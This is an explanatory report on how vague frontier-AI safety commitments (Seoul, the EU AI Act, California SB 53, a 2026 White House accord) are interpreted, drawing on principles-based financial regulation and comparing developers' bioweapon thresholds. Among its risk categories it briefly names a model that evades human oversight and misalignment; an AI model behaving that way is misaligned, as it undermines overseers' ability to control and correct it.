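# How Regulators and AI Developers Interpret Vague Safety Commitments

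## What the commitments say and why they are vague

Frontier AI developers are companies that train general-purpose AI models at or near the highest current capability. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Since 2023 these companies have made a series of safety commitments, which are public promises about how they will manage the risks of their models. Some are purely voluntary, while European Union or California law now backs others. Most of the wording is general. Developers promise "robust" security and "adequate" mitigations, and somebody then has to decide whether a particular model's security is robust. The developer usually decides first, by acting on its own reading. Officials may question that reading, outside testers and campaigners may offer another, and a court may one day choose between them.

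### The Seoul promise

At an AI summit they held in Seoul in May 2024, the governments of the UK and South Korea announced that 16 companies had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The companies included Amazon, Google, Meta, Mistral AI, OpenAI, Samsung and the Chinese developer Zhipu.ai. AGORA, an online archive of AI policy documents, holds a copy of the text, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). In paragraph II, the companies commit to setting thresholds at which severe risks from a model, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable". In paragraph IV, they commit, in the extreme, not to develop or deploy a model at all if they cannot keep its risks below the thresholds.

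An official checking a new model against that promise would not know how bad the harm had to be, because the companies gave no number of deaths or sum of money. They left themselves free to define a threshold by what a model can do, an estimate of risk, the safeguards in place or the setting of use. One company could therefore set its limit at a score on a biology test and another at a yearly probability of disaster. Both would have kept their promise, but nobody could compare their limits.

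The official also cannot tell who does the judging. Paragraph II uses the verb "deemed" without specifying who does the deeming. In paragraph IV the judge is the company, which may go ahead "only if they assess" that the remaining risk stays below the threshold. Home governments may give input on the thresholds "as appropriate", a phrase that occurs four times in the eight paragraphs. The signatories agreed that "it should be possible to assess" whether a model has crossed a threshold, but they named no test.

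The other paragraphs are worded similarly, and they fall under three outcomes. Under Outcome 1, on managing risk, companies will assess risks before deployment and, as appropriate, before and during training (I), set thresholds (II), explain how they will choose mitigations (III), say what they will do when a model reaches a threshold (IV), and keep investing in all of this (V). Under Outcome 2, on accountability, they promise to assign roles and enough resources (VI). Outcome 3 covers transparency. Companies will publish how they carry out the other commitments, except where publication would raise risk or reveal commercial secrets to a degree out of proportion to the public benefit (VII). They will also explain how, "if at all", outsiders take part in assessing the risks (VIII), so a company that involves no outsiders can comply by saying so.

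One promise that was easy to check was that each signatory would publish a safety framework before the next summit in France. The framework would set out which dangers the company watches for, how it responds to them, and what it means by "intolerable".

Governments had meant to supply part of the meaning. According to the UK government's press release of 22 May 2024, *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks concludes*, 27 nations and the EU agreed at Seoul to develop shared thresholds for "severe" risk. Michelle Donelan, then the UK technology secretary, said companies would set the levels of risk beyond which they would not release a model, and countries would work out where risks become severe. The governments' examples of severe risk were a model that meaningfully helps non-state groups make or use chemical or biological weapons, and one that evades human oversight. Beyond these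 examples, they had only an ambition to draw up proposals in time for the French summit. The companies' frameworks were due at the same summit, so companies had to decide which risks were intolerable before governments had agreed on a threshold for severe risk.

### Five texts and their readers

Before Seoul, in July 2023, seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) agreed with the Biden administration on eight voluntary commitments, which appear in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023). They include red-teaming, in which testers try to draw dangerous behaviour out of a model, and protection for model weights, the trained numbers that determine how a model behaves. Eight more companies joined that September. The signatories intended the commitments to last until regulation on substantially the same issues came into force.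 Neither this text nor the Seoul one carries any penalty, and a Seoul signatory that changes its approach only has to explain the change publicly.

The EU's AI Act legally binds every company that provides a general-purpose AI model on the EU market, and providers of the most advanced models must also address risks of large-scale harm. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) lists these risks as chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear incidents, loss of human control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights. Under the European Commission's *Article 101*, a provider that breaks the rules intentionally or negligently can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission has been able to impose these fines since 2 August 2026.

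Independent experts drafted a voluntary Code of Practice to accompany the Act, and the Commission published it in July 2025. Developers can show that they comply with the Act by following the Code. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI have signed, and xAI has signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta has not signed, according to Soares's *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (2026). It is still bound by the Act and must show compliance some other way. Although the Code is voluntary, the Commission must take a company's commitments under it into account when setting a fine.

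California's Senate Bill 53, which became law in September 2025, covers developers that use more than 10^26 computing operations to train a model. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue have heavier duties. They must publish a safety framework and comply with it, which makes a company's own wording legally binding. The full statute, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), sets a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. By comparison, the European ceiling for a company with a turnover of $10 billion would be $300 million.

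The newest text is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September 2026. "Super Intelligence" is the Trump administration's official term for AI. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the accord. The one-page text commits them to "four layers of controls and audits", according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*. President Trump called the standards "morally binding", but the agreement contains no penalty. According to El Cronista's *What is Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force'?*, it also seems to have no legal force.

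Several bodies interpret these texts, with very different powers. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises providers of general-purpose models. It can demand documents, run its own evaluations, order corrections and issue fines. It also chairs the Signatory Taskforce, in which companies that signed the Code discuss how to apply it. A Commission official told Soares that the office wanted a "constructive dialogue" with providers. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that the office also sent its first formal requests for information within a month of gaining its powers. The Court of Justice of the EU can cancel, reduce or increase any fine, so judges have the final say on what the Act means. In California, only the state's attorney general, its chief law officer, can sue for the civil penalties in SB 53, but employees who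 handle safety risks can go to court if a developer retaliates against them for reporting a danger. Attorneys general elsewhere in the United States have to rely on their own states' laws, such as those against deceiving consumers.

The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation test models and advise their governments, but neither can issue fines. They work largely by agreement with the companies. In May 2026, Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let the US center examine new models before release, according to the Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* (2026). The two bodies influence how a word like "severe" is interpreted through their findings and their choice of whom to share them with.

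Most of the texts include a role for outside evaluators, private organisations that test a developer's models or check its controls. Seoul's paragraph I mentions them, SB 53 requires large developers to describe how they use them, and the Accord calls for audits by an external firm. The developer generally hires the evaluator. Campaigners also interpret the texts and try to influence how officials read them. Shortly before the AI Office's powers began, researchers and civil-society groups urged the Commission to use those powers "with confidence and resolve". Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of the organisations behind the letter, told Soares that the first three to six months of enforcement would probably set the tone for years.

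### Principles and rules

Lawyers distinguish principles, which state an aim in general words, from rules, which state a specific act that somebody can check. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) applies this distinction to frontier AI. Its example of a principle is that AI systems "should be safe and secure". One of its example rules requires developers to fine-tune models using reinforcement learning from human feedback, a training method in which people rate a model's answers. Anyone with access to the training records could quickly check compliance with that rule. But a developer could follow it exactly and still release a dangerous model, and the rule would become pointless once a better method came along. The principle avoids both problems, but people can disagree about what "safe" requires.

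The two are ends of a spectrum, and different parts of one text can fall at different points on it. SB 53 requires a developer to report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, which is plainly a rule. Its definition of "catastrophic risk" is less precise. The harm must involve more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. But the definition covers only a "foreseeable and material" risk that a model will "materially contribute" to such harm, and it doesn't specify how likely the harm must be for the risk to count as material. Each developer must choose a probability threshold or do without one.

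A commitment's legal force also doesn't depend on how specific its wording is. The AI Act's duty to address large-scale risks is broad, yet it carries heavy fines. Some of the 2023 White House commitments were quite detailed but carried no fines. For instance, one said that a watermark should identify the service or model that made the content.

Schuett and colleagues recommend that policymakers start by requiring developers to follow mostly broad principles rather than specific rules, have regulators and third parties closely monitor how developers comply, and urgently build up regulators' capacity. They think requirements should probably become more rule-like over time. They explicitly assume that the risks are poorly understood and change fast, that many safety practices are new, and that developers are best placed to improve those practices. They also assume that developers' incentives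 differ from the public interest, that regulators have limited expertise and access to information, that regulators can judge a company's practices better than they can write detailed rules, and that developers can cope with the uncertainty. They concede that anyone who rejects these assumptions might reasonably prefer more rules.

The step about judging is the doubtful one. Assessing what one company has done plausibly takes less foresight than writing a rule for every company, but the assessor still has to know what the company has done, and the paper assumes that regulators have limited access to information. Its recommendation therefore depends heavily on the oversight and extra capacity arriving in time. Without them, only the developer would know enough to interpret what a principle requires of it, and the paper assumes that the developer's incentives differ from the public's.

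### Where the vagueness comes from

Some of the vagueness comes from a lack of knowledge. In the 2023 commitments, the White House and the companies described "robust" red-teaming as essential and, in the next sentence, called the evaluation of models "an open area of scientific inquiry". The companies were promising robust red-teaming although no accepted standard for it existed. A precise requirement written that summer would have been guesswork, and a wrong number in a law can do more damage than a vague word because companies will work to meet that number.

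Politics is another cause of vagueness, most clearly in California. In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a broader bill on the same models, and then convened a group of experts whose report became the basis for SB 53. A committee analysis in the California Assembly called the new bill much narrower than its predecessor and "very light-touch". According to an analysis from the California Legislature, late amendments cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, narrowed some categories of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm, and exempted false or misleading statements that a developer made in good faith and that were "reasonable under the circumstances". The first two changes only weakened the law, but the exemption made it vaguer, because a court will have to decide what was reasonable.

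Compromise can also leave details out of a commitment. Ee and O'Brien, in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, noted that the 2023 announcement had companies releasing model weights "only when intended", with no guidance on how a company should decide to release them. At the time, Meta let anyone download some of its most advanced models, and most of the other signatories were reluctant to do the same. A criterion for release would have forced one side to give way. Ee and O'Brien also found no statement of how red-teaming results would affect deployment decisions, which red-teaming is supposed to inform.

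Drafters sometimes keep commitments vague on purpose, even where they could be precise today, because they expect the facts to change. The Seoul signatories reserved the right to change their approach as the science evolved, provided they explained the change in public. The Accord's signatories committed to "robust internal controls" (quoted in Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*) but left the minimum standards for those controls until later. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) gives the date for those standards as 31 January 2027, four months after the signing.

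A law can also allow for change by setting precise terms and reviewing them regularly. SB 53 uses an exact figure for computing power and requires California's Department of Technology to recommend every year, starting by January 2027, whether to update the definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer. This takes staff and a legislature willing to act on the advice. Vague wording doesn't need regular updates, but it can leave unclear which models are covered. The 2023 commitments apply only to models more powerful than "the current industry frontier", with GPT-4 and Claude 2 among the examples. If "current" means July 2023, the commitments cover nearly every leading model since, but if the frontier moves with the industry, they don't cover a model that only matches the best competing one.

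The remaining explanation for the vagueness is self-interest. It is hard to show that a company has broken a promise of "robust" controls, and harder still when the company judges its own remaining risk, as under Seoul's paragraph IV. Schuett and colleagues assume that developers' incentives differ from the public's. Governments have interests here too. El Cronista reported that Trump has ruled out federal AI regulation and praised the signatories' "tremendous self-policing". A one-page accord without definitions suits his administration, which wants an agreement but not a law.

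It is hard to tell from a commitment's wording why it is vague. A careful scientist who did not know how to measure a risk would write "adequately mitigated", and so would a lawyer who wanted to keep a client's options open. Vagueness that comes from ignorance should shrink as tests improve, so a company that keeps using the vague term after it has a good test is probably protecting itself. But outsiders usually have to rely on the company to tell them which tests it has.

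## How dialogue gives a broad principle a shared meaning

People can read the same broad commitment and expect different things from it, and adding detail doesn't always resolve the difference. *Making a success of Principles-based regulation* (Black, Hopper and Band, 2007) illustrates this with "consideration", which English law requires in a contract. Lawyers know what the word demands, but hardly anyone else does. The paper concludes that a rule's certainty depends less on its detail than on whether the regulator, the firm and the court agree about its meaning. A promise of "adequate" safeguards could therefore become fairly precise without any change to its wording.

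Black's account of how such agreement forms draws mostly on finance, where British officials tried principles-based regulation on a large scale. Under this approach, a regulator sets broadly worded standards and leaves firms to work out how to meet them, under supervision.

### How a shared reading forms

Black and colleagues compared three ways a regulator could require brokers to carry out their customers' orders promptly. The first is to tell brokers to complete every order of under 10,000 securities within one business day. Anyone can check whether a broker complied, but a broker can combine small orders into a big one to escape the deadline, and some customers would do better if the broker took longer. The second is a longer rule that defines "customer" and "order" and lists the exceptions. It would fit the purpose better, but it would be harder to apply, and a determined firm would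 find gaps in the list. The third is to tell brokers to pay due regard to their customers' interests and treat them fairly. Firms would struggle to evade that instruction, but they might not be sure what it required.

The wording about fairness comes from a real principle of the Financial Services Authority (FSA), which then supervised British banks, insurers and brokers. In an initiative called Treating Customers Fairly, the FSA asked each firm to work out what fairness meant in its own business. The firm wrote a definition, looked for places where it fell short, planned and made changes, and monitored the results. FSA staff then examined how firms designed and sold their products, published examples of good and poor practice, made speeches, and let firms know that they could be fined. Firms adjusted, and the cycle began again. In this way the FSA changed a good deal of behaviour without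 writing new rules.

Black calls these exchanges regulatory conversations. In *Regulatory Conversations* (2002), the term covers communication among everyone involved in regulation, including advisers and trade bodies as well as officials and firms. She argues that these conversations are part of regulation itself, and that people use them both to coordinate and to fight. One fight in the fairness initiative was over what counted as evidence that firms had met their duty to sell customers suitable products. Some firms proposed surveys showing that customers were satisfied. The FSA objected that financial products are hard to understand, so a customer could be satisfied with an unsuitable one. In *The Rise, Fall and Fate of Principles Based Regulation*, Black (2010) uses such cases to stress that the parties have to defend their reading of a principle by reference to its aim, even when they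 agree on that reading.

After enough rounds, the participants begin to predict one another's answers. This happened on AIM, the London Stock Exchange's market for smaller companies, where each company must keep a "nominated adviser" to guide it on the market's rules. The rules didn't specify how much of its share capital a company had to offer to the public, but regular participants knew that the exchange's rule of thumb was at least 10%. Black (2008), in *Forms and Paradoxes of Principles Based Regulation*, calls such a group an interpretive community, meaning people who share enough assumptions and practice to read a text the same way. Outsiders without that background can disrupt the shared understanding, and in 2007 the exchange had to restate its rules to make some of it explicit.

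One regime can contain several interpretive communities. Lawyers learn to read legal texts by settled methods, while regulators tend to ask what a provision is for and what each reading would lead to. Regulators also don't always feel bound by their earlier decisions. A developer's lawyers and the officials who supervise it could therefore discuss "adequate" safeguards at length and still interpret the word differently.

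Someone then has to make the final decision about what the principle means. In finance, the regulator, a tribunal or an ombudsman did this, depending on the dispute. Voluntary standards have no obvious equivalent. In *'Says who?'*, Black (2017) studied three international bodies that issue standards without a formal legal basis, including the International Accounting Standards Board and the Forest Stewardship Council. She found that they have to keep earning authority over what their own standards mean, partly by showing that the standards work. Nobody has even that kind of authority over the Seoul commitments of 2024, so each company that made them can keep using its own interpretation.

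### Black's forms and paradoxes

In 2008, Black distinguished four forms of principles-based regulation. A regime is formally principles-based if its written rules include broad principles. It is substantively principles-based if regulators and firms discuss what provisions mean, regulators negotiate before they punish and focus on outcomes, and firms take more responsibility for deciding what to do while regulators examine their internal controls. Full principles-based regulation combines the written principles with these practices. It becomes polycentric when other parties, such as trade associations and consultants, help work out what the principles mean. By 2010, Black no longer treated "full" as a separate form and contrasted principles aimed at individual firms with principles that coordinate a network of regulators.

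Written principles and principles-based practice can exist without each other. British Columbia's new principles-based securities statute never came into force, but the province's securities commission still changed how it monitored and enforced its existing rules. Before the American energy company Enron collapsed amid an accounting scandal, the relevant accounting provisions in the United States and Britain were almost identical, but the two countries applied them differently.

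Under this scheme the Seoul commitments are purely formal, since they contain principles but have no supervisor. California's SB 53 adds legal force, but an attorney general has fewer occasions for repeated discussion than a supervisor does. The EU comes closest to the full and polycentric forms, because it has broad duties and a supervisor, and its Code of Practice brings in outside experts and a taskforce of signatories. The Code also resembles the guidance that industry bodies wrote and the FSA formally confirmed. The FSA called this guidance a "shield" and not a "sword", because a firm that followed it could cite it in its defence, but the FSA would not treat a departure from it as a breach.

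Black also identified seven paradoxes, or ways in which the approach can defeat its own purposes. The interpretive paradox is that general words can acquire very specific meanings in practice. The communicative paradox is that plain language helps managers understand a duty but can confuse lawyers, and too much guidance can confuse everyone. The compliance paradox is that firms free to choose how they comply may all play safe and do the same thing. The enforcement paradox is that principles lose credibility if nobody enforces them, while harsh enforcement drives firms to demand detailed rules. The internal management paradox is that having to exercise more judgement gives strong compliance departments more influence but overwhelms weak ones. The ethical paradox is that a duty to think about what is right can turn into a calculation of what the firm can get away with. The trust paradox is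 that the approach can build trust between regulators and firms but can't work unless they already trust each other.

The interpretive paradox matters a great deal to anyone outside the conversation. AIM's 10% figure did little harm because everyone who needed it knew it. But officials can settle on a fixed reading to avoid thinking through each case again, and never announce it. If the AI Office began to treat a certain test as the mark of "adequate" risk assessment and told only signatories, a non-signatory such as Meta would have to guess what counted as adequate.

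The compliance paradox arises from what Black calls interpretive risk, the chance that a firm reads a principle in good faith and the regulator later rejects its reading. Regulators can reduce this risk by issuing guidance, or reduce its consequences by going easier on firms that took reasonable care. If they do neither, firms fall back on practices they know the regulator has accepted. Consultants add to the uniformity. Treating Customers Fairly created a lively market for advisers, who sold broadly similar systems to many firms, and Black mentions anecdotal reports of an "arms race" to buy the most expensive ones. Frontier AI developers could converge in the same way by hiring the same few evaluators. Regulators would find it easier to compare the developers, but a danger that one evaluator missed would probably go unnoticed at several companies.

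Black regards trust as the key to most of the other paradoxes. A firm that doubts whether a practice is fair can ask the regulator, but it then has to admit what it has been doing, so it will ask only if it expects a clear answer and no punishment for the question. The regulator will leave matters to the firm's judgement only if it believes the firm's account of itself and expects the firm to aim higher than the legal minimum. When both sides behave as hoped, each has a reason to be more open the next time. These conversations therefore build trust, but the first one already requires some. Black calls this the hardest paradox to resolve and says principles alone can't create the trust they need. A regulator that can inspect a firm's work directly has an easier start, because it can check first and extend trust as the checks come out well.

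### The Financial Services Authority before and after 2008

The FSA inherited most of its eleven Principles for Businesses from an earlier regulator, the Securities and Investments Board. According to Black, the Board had written its ten principles mainly to assert its authority over the industry's self-regulatory bodies. At first, the FSA told firms it would rarely punish anyone for breaching a principle alone.

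Five traders in Citigroup's London office, in what became known as the "Dr Evil" trades, sold €12.9 billion of European government bonds within seconds and then bought back €3.8 billion at lower prices, disrupting several markets for days. No specific rule prohibited the strategy because no rule-maker had imagined it. In June 2005 the FSA fined the bank £4 million and made it give up its £9.96 million profit, relying only on the principles that firms must act with due care and diligence and must manage their risks properly. A year later John Tiner, then the FSA's chief executive, told an enforcement conference that "the Principles are rules" and that the FSA would increasingly enforce them on their own (quoted in Black, 2007, *Principles based regulation*). The share of FSA enforcement actions based solely on principles rose from 30% in 2006/07 to 44% in 2007/08.

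By 2007 the FSA was presenting itself as a principles-based regulator, though its handbook still ran to several thousand pages. It said that detailed rules had failed to stop firms from selling people the wrong financial products, and that broad standards would last longer in a fast-changing market and be easier for senior managers to understand. It also expected firms to follow the spirit of a principle where they had followed only the letter of a rule. Politicians liked the approach because London was competing with New York for financial business, and "light touch" regulation was a selling point.

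The FSA supervised firms more closely in the retail market than it supervised the big banks. It made retail firms produce evidence of fair treatment at every stage of a product's life and send mystery shoppers to check their own sales staff. With the big banks, it mostly checked that the right procedures and reporting lines existed, and left business strategy to the management. Lord Turner, who became the FSA's chair during the financial crisis, told MPs that officials had relied too much on markets to correct themselves. He also said that politicians had pressed the FSA to be less intrusive instead of asking whether it was looking closely enough.

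In September 2007 depositors queued to withdraw their money from Northern Rock, a mortgage lender. Under its own arrangements, the FSA was meant to keep the bank under "close and continuous" supervision, but its supervisors had only remote and occasional contact with it, while the rest of the FSA assumed they were doing far more monitoring. The House of Commons Treasury Committee called the episode a "substantial failure of regulation". In Black's terms, the FSA had issued its principles and Northern Rock had applied them, but the FSA had hardly reacted, so the two could not form a shared reading of prudent banking.

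After the crisis the FSA kept all eleven principles but changed how it supervised large firms. Its chief executive, Hector Sants, said in 2009 that a principles-based approach "does not work with individuals who have no principles". The FSA increased its supervisory staff by 30% and began to question banks' business models. It also began interviewing candidates for the most influential jobs in financial firms, holding 332 interviews between October 2008 and January 2010 and rejecting 25 applicants. Fines rose by 53% in 2009/10. Black concluded that principles-based regulation had lost the trust it needed, and that this might end it in practice. By then the government was consulting on whether to split up the FSA.

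Critics concluded that principles had been an excuse for lax supervision, and they had some evidence. The FSA routinely defended not interfering in business decisions by citing its statutory duty to consider the responsibilities of firms' managers. Principles also make inaction harder to spot. When a firm breaks a numerical limit and the regulator does nothing, anyone with the figures can see it, but few outsiders can tell when a regulator has failed to ask whether a bank is prudent.

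The Canadian law professor Cristie Ford rejected the critics' conclusion in *Principles-Based Securities Regulation in the Wake of the Global Financial Crisis*. She agreed that shared regulation turns into self-regulation when officials stop taking an active and sceptical part in it. But she thought that a hands-off regulator would undermine any kind of rulebook, and that detailed rules would be worse suited to fast-moving markets. She argued that regulators need enough staff, information and expertise to stand up to industry, and that they have to cope with complexity, if necessary by adding a few firm limits such as capital requirements. She also wanted regulators to be more diverse and more independent of industry.

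If we blame every failure under principles on a weak regulator, no failure can ever count against principles. The FSA's record offers a fairer test, since the same organisation applied the same principles in the same years but was intrusive with retail firms and deferential to large banks. The principles can't explain that difference. Black's explanation is political: retail customers were voters, while wholesale banks could move to another country. She suggests that the FSA was, if anything, "not principles based enough" in supervising the big banks. Still, the retail programme shows only that supervision under a principle can be demanding. Black wrote in 2008 that nobody yet knew whether the programme had reduced mis-selling.

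Frontier AI looks more like wholesale banking than the retail market, because a few wealthy companies matter most, governments want to host them, and the public rarely deals with the regulator. Ford is probably right that principles work under a strong supervisor, but the British case suggests that governments competing for an industry may not provide one.

### Principles first for frontier AI

Schuett and colleagues propose starting with principles, under close oversight, and adding rules later. They suggest that a developer might have to submit a safety case before release, which is a structured argument, with evidence, that the system is safe enough. Regulators would need powers to investigate and to correct bad practice, and some might work permanently in developers' offices. Outside bodies would test models for dangerous abilities and check whether companies had followed their own policies.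 In time, regulators should be able to judge a safety case without outside help. Rules could come first where the right safeguards are already known, where researchers outside the companies can improve safety equally well, or where legal certainty matters most. American nuclear regulators began with specific rules written by in-house experts and later adopted a more principles-based approach.

The proposal rests on seven assumptions, lettered A to G. The first two, that the risks are poorly understood and changing (A) and that many safety practices are new (B), still look sound. The White House Accord's signatories put off defining their "robust" controls, as one would expect if nobody had a settled definition. If the minimum standards due in January 2027 are both specific and useful, they will weaken assumption B for internal controls.

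Assumption C, that developers are best placed to improve safety practices, rests on their staff, their money and their unrestricted access to their own models. Government testers in the UK and the United States have since gained some access too, though largely because the companies allow it. The paper admits that assumption D, that developers' incentives differ from the public interest, is a reason for both rules and principles, because companies can't be trusted to interpret principles but will also game rules. So D supports close supervision, whether supervisors apply rules or principles.

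Events have cast the most doubt on assumption E, that regulators have little expertise or access to information. It was plainly true in 2024, but the EU's AI Office has since gained investigatory powers and begun to use them. Officials may still lack the expertise to judge the documents they receive. Assumption F, that regulators can judge a company's practices more easily than they can write detailed rules, remains largely untested because the AI Office has had those powers only since August 2026. Assumption G, that frontier developers can cope with uncertainty, referred to a handful of companies worth billions. California's lighter duties for smaller developers suggest that legislators did not expect smaller companies to cope as easily.

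The order of events is a bigger problem for the proposal than any single assumption. Schuett and colleagues wanted oversight and regulatory capacity alongside the principles, but the principles came first. Companies made the Seoul promises in May 2024, and more than two years passed before the AI Office could fine anyone. California still has no supervisor whose job is to discuss each framework with its author. Ford's warning about regulators who don't take part applies to these gaps. Developers had time to form their own ways of interpreting the principles, and any regulator who now wants a different reading has to argue against established practice.

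### When conversation turns into capture

Regulatory capture happens when a regulator comes to serve the interests of the firms it oversees. The best-known version of the idea is the economist George Stigler's 1971 argument that industries seek out regulation and shape it for their own benefit. The usual explanation is that a few firms have a lot at stake and organise easily, while each member of the public has little at stake and hardly notices. Capture doesn't require bribery, because officials may come to see the problem as the firms do.

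Officials rely on firms for the facts, and tend to absorb the firms' vocabulary and sense of what is practical along with them. The same people meet repeatedly and come to share assumptions, which is how an interpretive community forms. Consultants and advisers join in, but consumers rarely do, as Black notes. Her *Regulatory conversations* (2002) argues that language carries the values of the groups that use it and can entrench one orthodoxy. If officials and developers get used to calling a risk "acceptable" whenever it passes a certain test, anyone who questions the test will seem not to understand the term.

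When a regulator stays silent about how a firm interprets a principle, that interpretation becomes harder to change. A firm that has followed a practice for years without complaint can object that any penalty would be retrospective. The Securities and Investments Board faced this objection when it ordered firms to review pensions they had mis-sold for years without any regulatory response. It went ahead because it had the will and some political support. Black warns that a regulator without such backing may be reluctant to act even on conduct that arguably breaches a principle.

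Regulatory capture and healthy agreement can feel much the same to the people involved. In both, members of the group understand one another, have few disputes and can predict the regulator's answer. Predictability therefore can't show that an interpretation is good. A better test is whether outsiders who know the facts and care about the principle's aim would also accept the interpretation.

Involving third parties is the most direct way to apply that test. Ford blames part of the financial crisis on groupthink among regulators and bankers, and suggests that a wider public, beyond technical experts, should help decide what principles mean. For AI, that could include independent researchers and civil-society groups as well as evaluators. Their independence matters more than their number. The consultants in the fairness initiative were third parties, but firms paid them and they helped to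 make firms alike. An evaluator that depends on a developer for fees and access to models has similar reasons not to challenge an agreed interpretation.

If published minutes show which questions came up, who argued for which interpretation and what the regulator decided, outsiders can object before the interpretation becomes standard practice, and developers who missed the meeting can learn what the regulator expects. The minutes have to be easy to find. The FSA scattered its views on fairness across speeches and policy papers, and compliance staff searched each one for signs of a change. But publication may make companies speak less frankly, and some details about dangerous capabilities should stay secret. A regulator can partly address these problems by publishing its interpretation and the arguments for it without the technical evidence.

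Written reasons add a further check, since an official who must explain how a reading serves the principle's aim will find it harder to adopt one merely because it suits firms. Reasons also let people compare cases, which matters if regulators don't treat their past decisions as binding, and they give a court something to examine on appeal. In finance, a 2007 decision by an appeal tribunal led Black to think the tribunal might expect the FSA to tell firms quite precisely what it required of them, even where no detailed rule existed.

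All these safeguards work better if the regulator can find things out for itself, because minutes and reasons are of limited use when officials have only the company's word for the facts. Ford wants regulators to have enough staff and reliable information about the industry, to check that information independently, and to stay sceptical of what firms tell them.

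## How developers write the first interpretation

Developers usually explain what they mean by "adequate" safeguards in safety frameworks they write themselves, before any official asks. Later readers of the commitments therefore tend to start from the developers' interpretation.

### From a promise to a procedure

A company that has promised to manage severe risk has to settle six things before its staff can act on the promise. It names a risk, such as biological weapons, and describes a pathway to harm, which the industry calls a threat model. For example, a few people with some scientific training might use a chatbot to solve laboratory problems that would otherwise have stopped them. The company sets a capability threshold, the level of ability at which a model would make that pathway much more likely to succeed. It chooses a test, because nobody can directly observe whether a model has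 reached the threshold, and lists the safeguards that apply once a model does. It also says who decides whether a model has reached the threshold and whether the safeguards are good enough.

If a company leaves a risk out of its safety framework, its staff have no threshold or test for it. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, compares the frameworks that 12 companies had published by December 2025. METR is a non-profit that tests AI models, and it proposed frameworks of this kind in 2023. Most of the companies watched for biological weapons and cyberattacks, but their lists otherwise differed. Meta's covered only cybersecurity and chemical and biological risks. Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation, automated machine-learning research and misalignment, which means models pursuing goals their developers did not intend. Cohere chose malware, child sexual exploitation,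 insecure code and illegal discrimination.

How easily a company can study a risk also affects how it treats that risk. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to meet Californian and EU requirements, concentrates on biological and chemical threats. OpenAI is still developing threat models for nuclear and radiological weapons, partly because nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside classified settings. It calls its approach to harmful manipulation exploratory, and thinks monitoring after release may work better than testing before it. The EU's Code of Practice asks signatories to set measurable tiers for each systemic risk they identify, so the AI Office will have to decide whether an exploratory approach is enough.

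### One danger in three frameworks

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all set thresholds for AI help with biological weapons. Anthropic's are in version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect in July. OpenAI's are numbered tiers in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, and its older *Preparedness Framework* (2025) uses the same wording for levels it calls High and Critical. Google DeepMind's are in its *Frontier Safety Framework*, which reached version 3.1 in April 2026, but the Google wording below comes from version 3.0, published in September 2025.

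| Threshold | Who gets the help | What they can then do | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, lower | People with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree | Make or obtain, and use, chemical or biological weapons that could cause catastrophic damage | Not stated |
| OpenAI, Tier 2 (High) | Novices with a basic relevant technical background | Create known biological or chemical threats | Tools available in 2021 |
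| Google DeepMind, uplift level 1 | Actors with low to medium resources | Cause additional expected harm "at severe scale" | No generative AI |
| Anthropic, upper | A well-resourced team | Develop and use novel weapons with consequences like those of COVID-19 or worse | The best AI models of 2023 |
| OpenAI, Tier 3 (Critical) | An expert, or a model working with tools and no human | Develop a highly dangerous novel threat, or complete the production of a novel or regulated one | Not stated |

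Anthropic and OpenAI describe almost the same person at the lower threshold, someone with basic scientific training who could not make such a weapon without help. Google DeepMind instead defines its actors by their resources. A trained biologist working alone with little money could count under Google DeepMind's threshold, while OpenAI's Tier 2 covers only novices.

The last column has a large effect on the result, because a model's danger depends on what its user could have done without it. OpenAI compares its models with what was possible in 2021, before ChatGPT, and Google DeepMind compares its models with a world without generative AI. If they instead compared new models with those already on the market, each release would seem to add only a little danger, and a company could go from a harmless model to a dangerous one without any release crossing the threshold.

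None of these thresholds quantifies the help. OpenAI asks whether it is "meaningful" and Anthropic whether it is significant. Anthropic's upper threshold is the most concrete. It describes a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading programmes doing work that would otherwise have required recruiting one of perhaps a few hundred specialists.

The companies' views of what counts as evidence have moved closer together. OpenAI starts with evaluations that approximate dangerous abilities, and decides in advance which scores would suggest that a model may have reached a threshold. A low score can help rule that out, but a high score doesn't prove it, so OpenAI adds tests by human experts and outside parties before making "a holistic judgment". In some cases where it couldn't rule out that a model had reached the threshold, it has treated the model as if it had.

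Anthropic used to specify its tests in advance. In October 2024 it began asking staff instead to make an affirmative case that a model was far enough from each threshold. That case became hard to make for biology. In a post explaining its February 2026 revision, Anthropic (2026) reported that its models passed most of the quick tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but that these tests alone could not show that the risk was high. The results of a long laboratory trial it supported were also ambiguous, partly because more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. Like OpenAI, Anthropic applied the safeguards despite this uncertainty.

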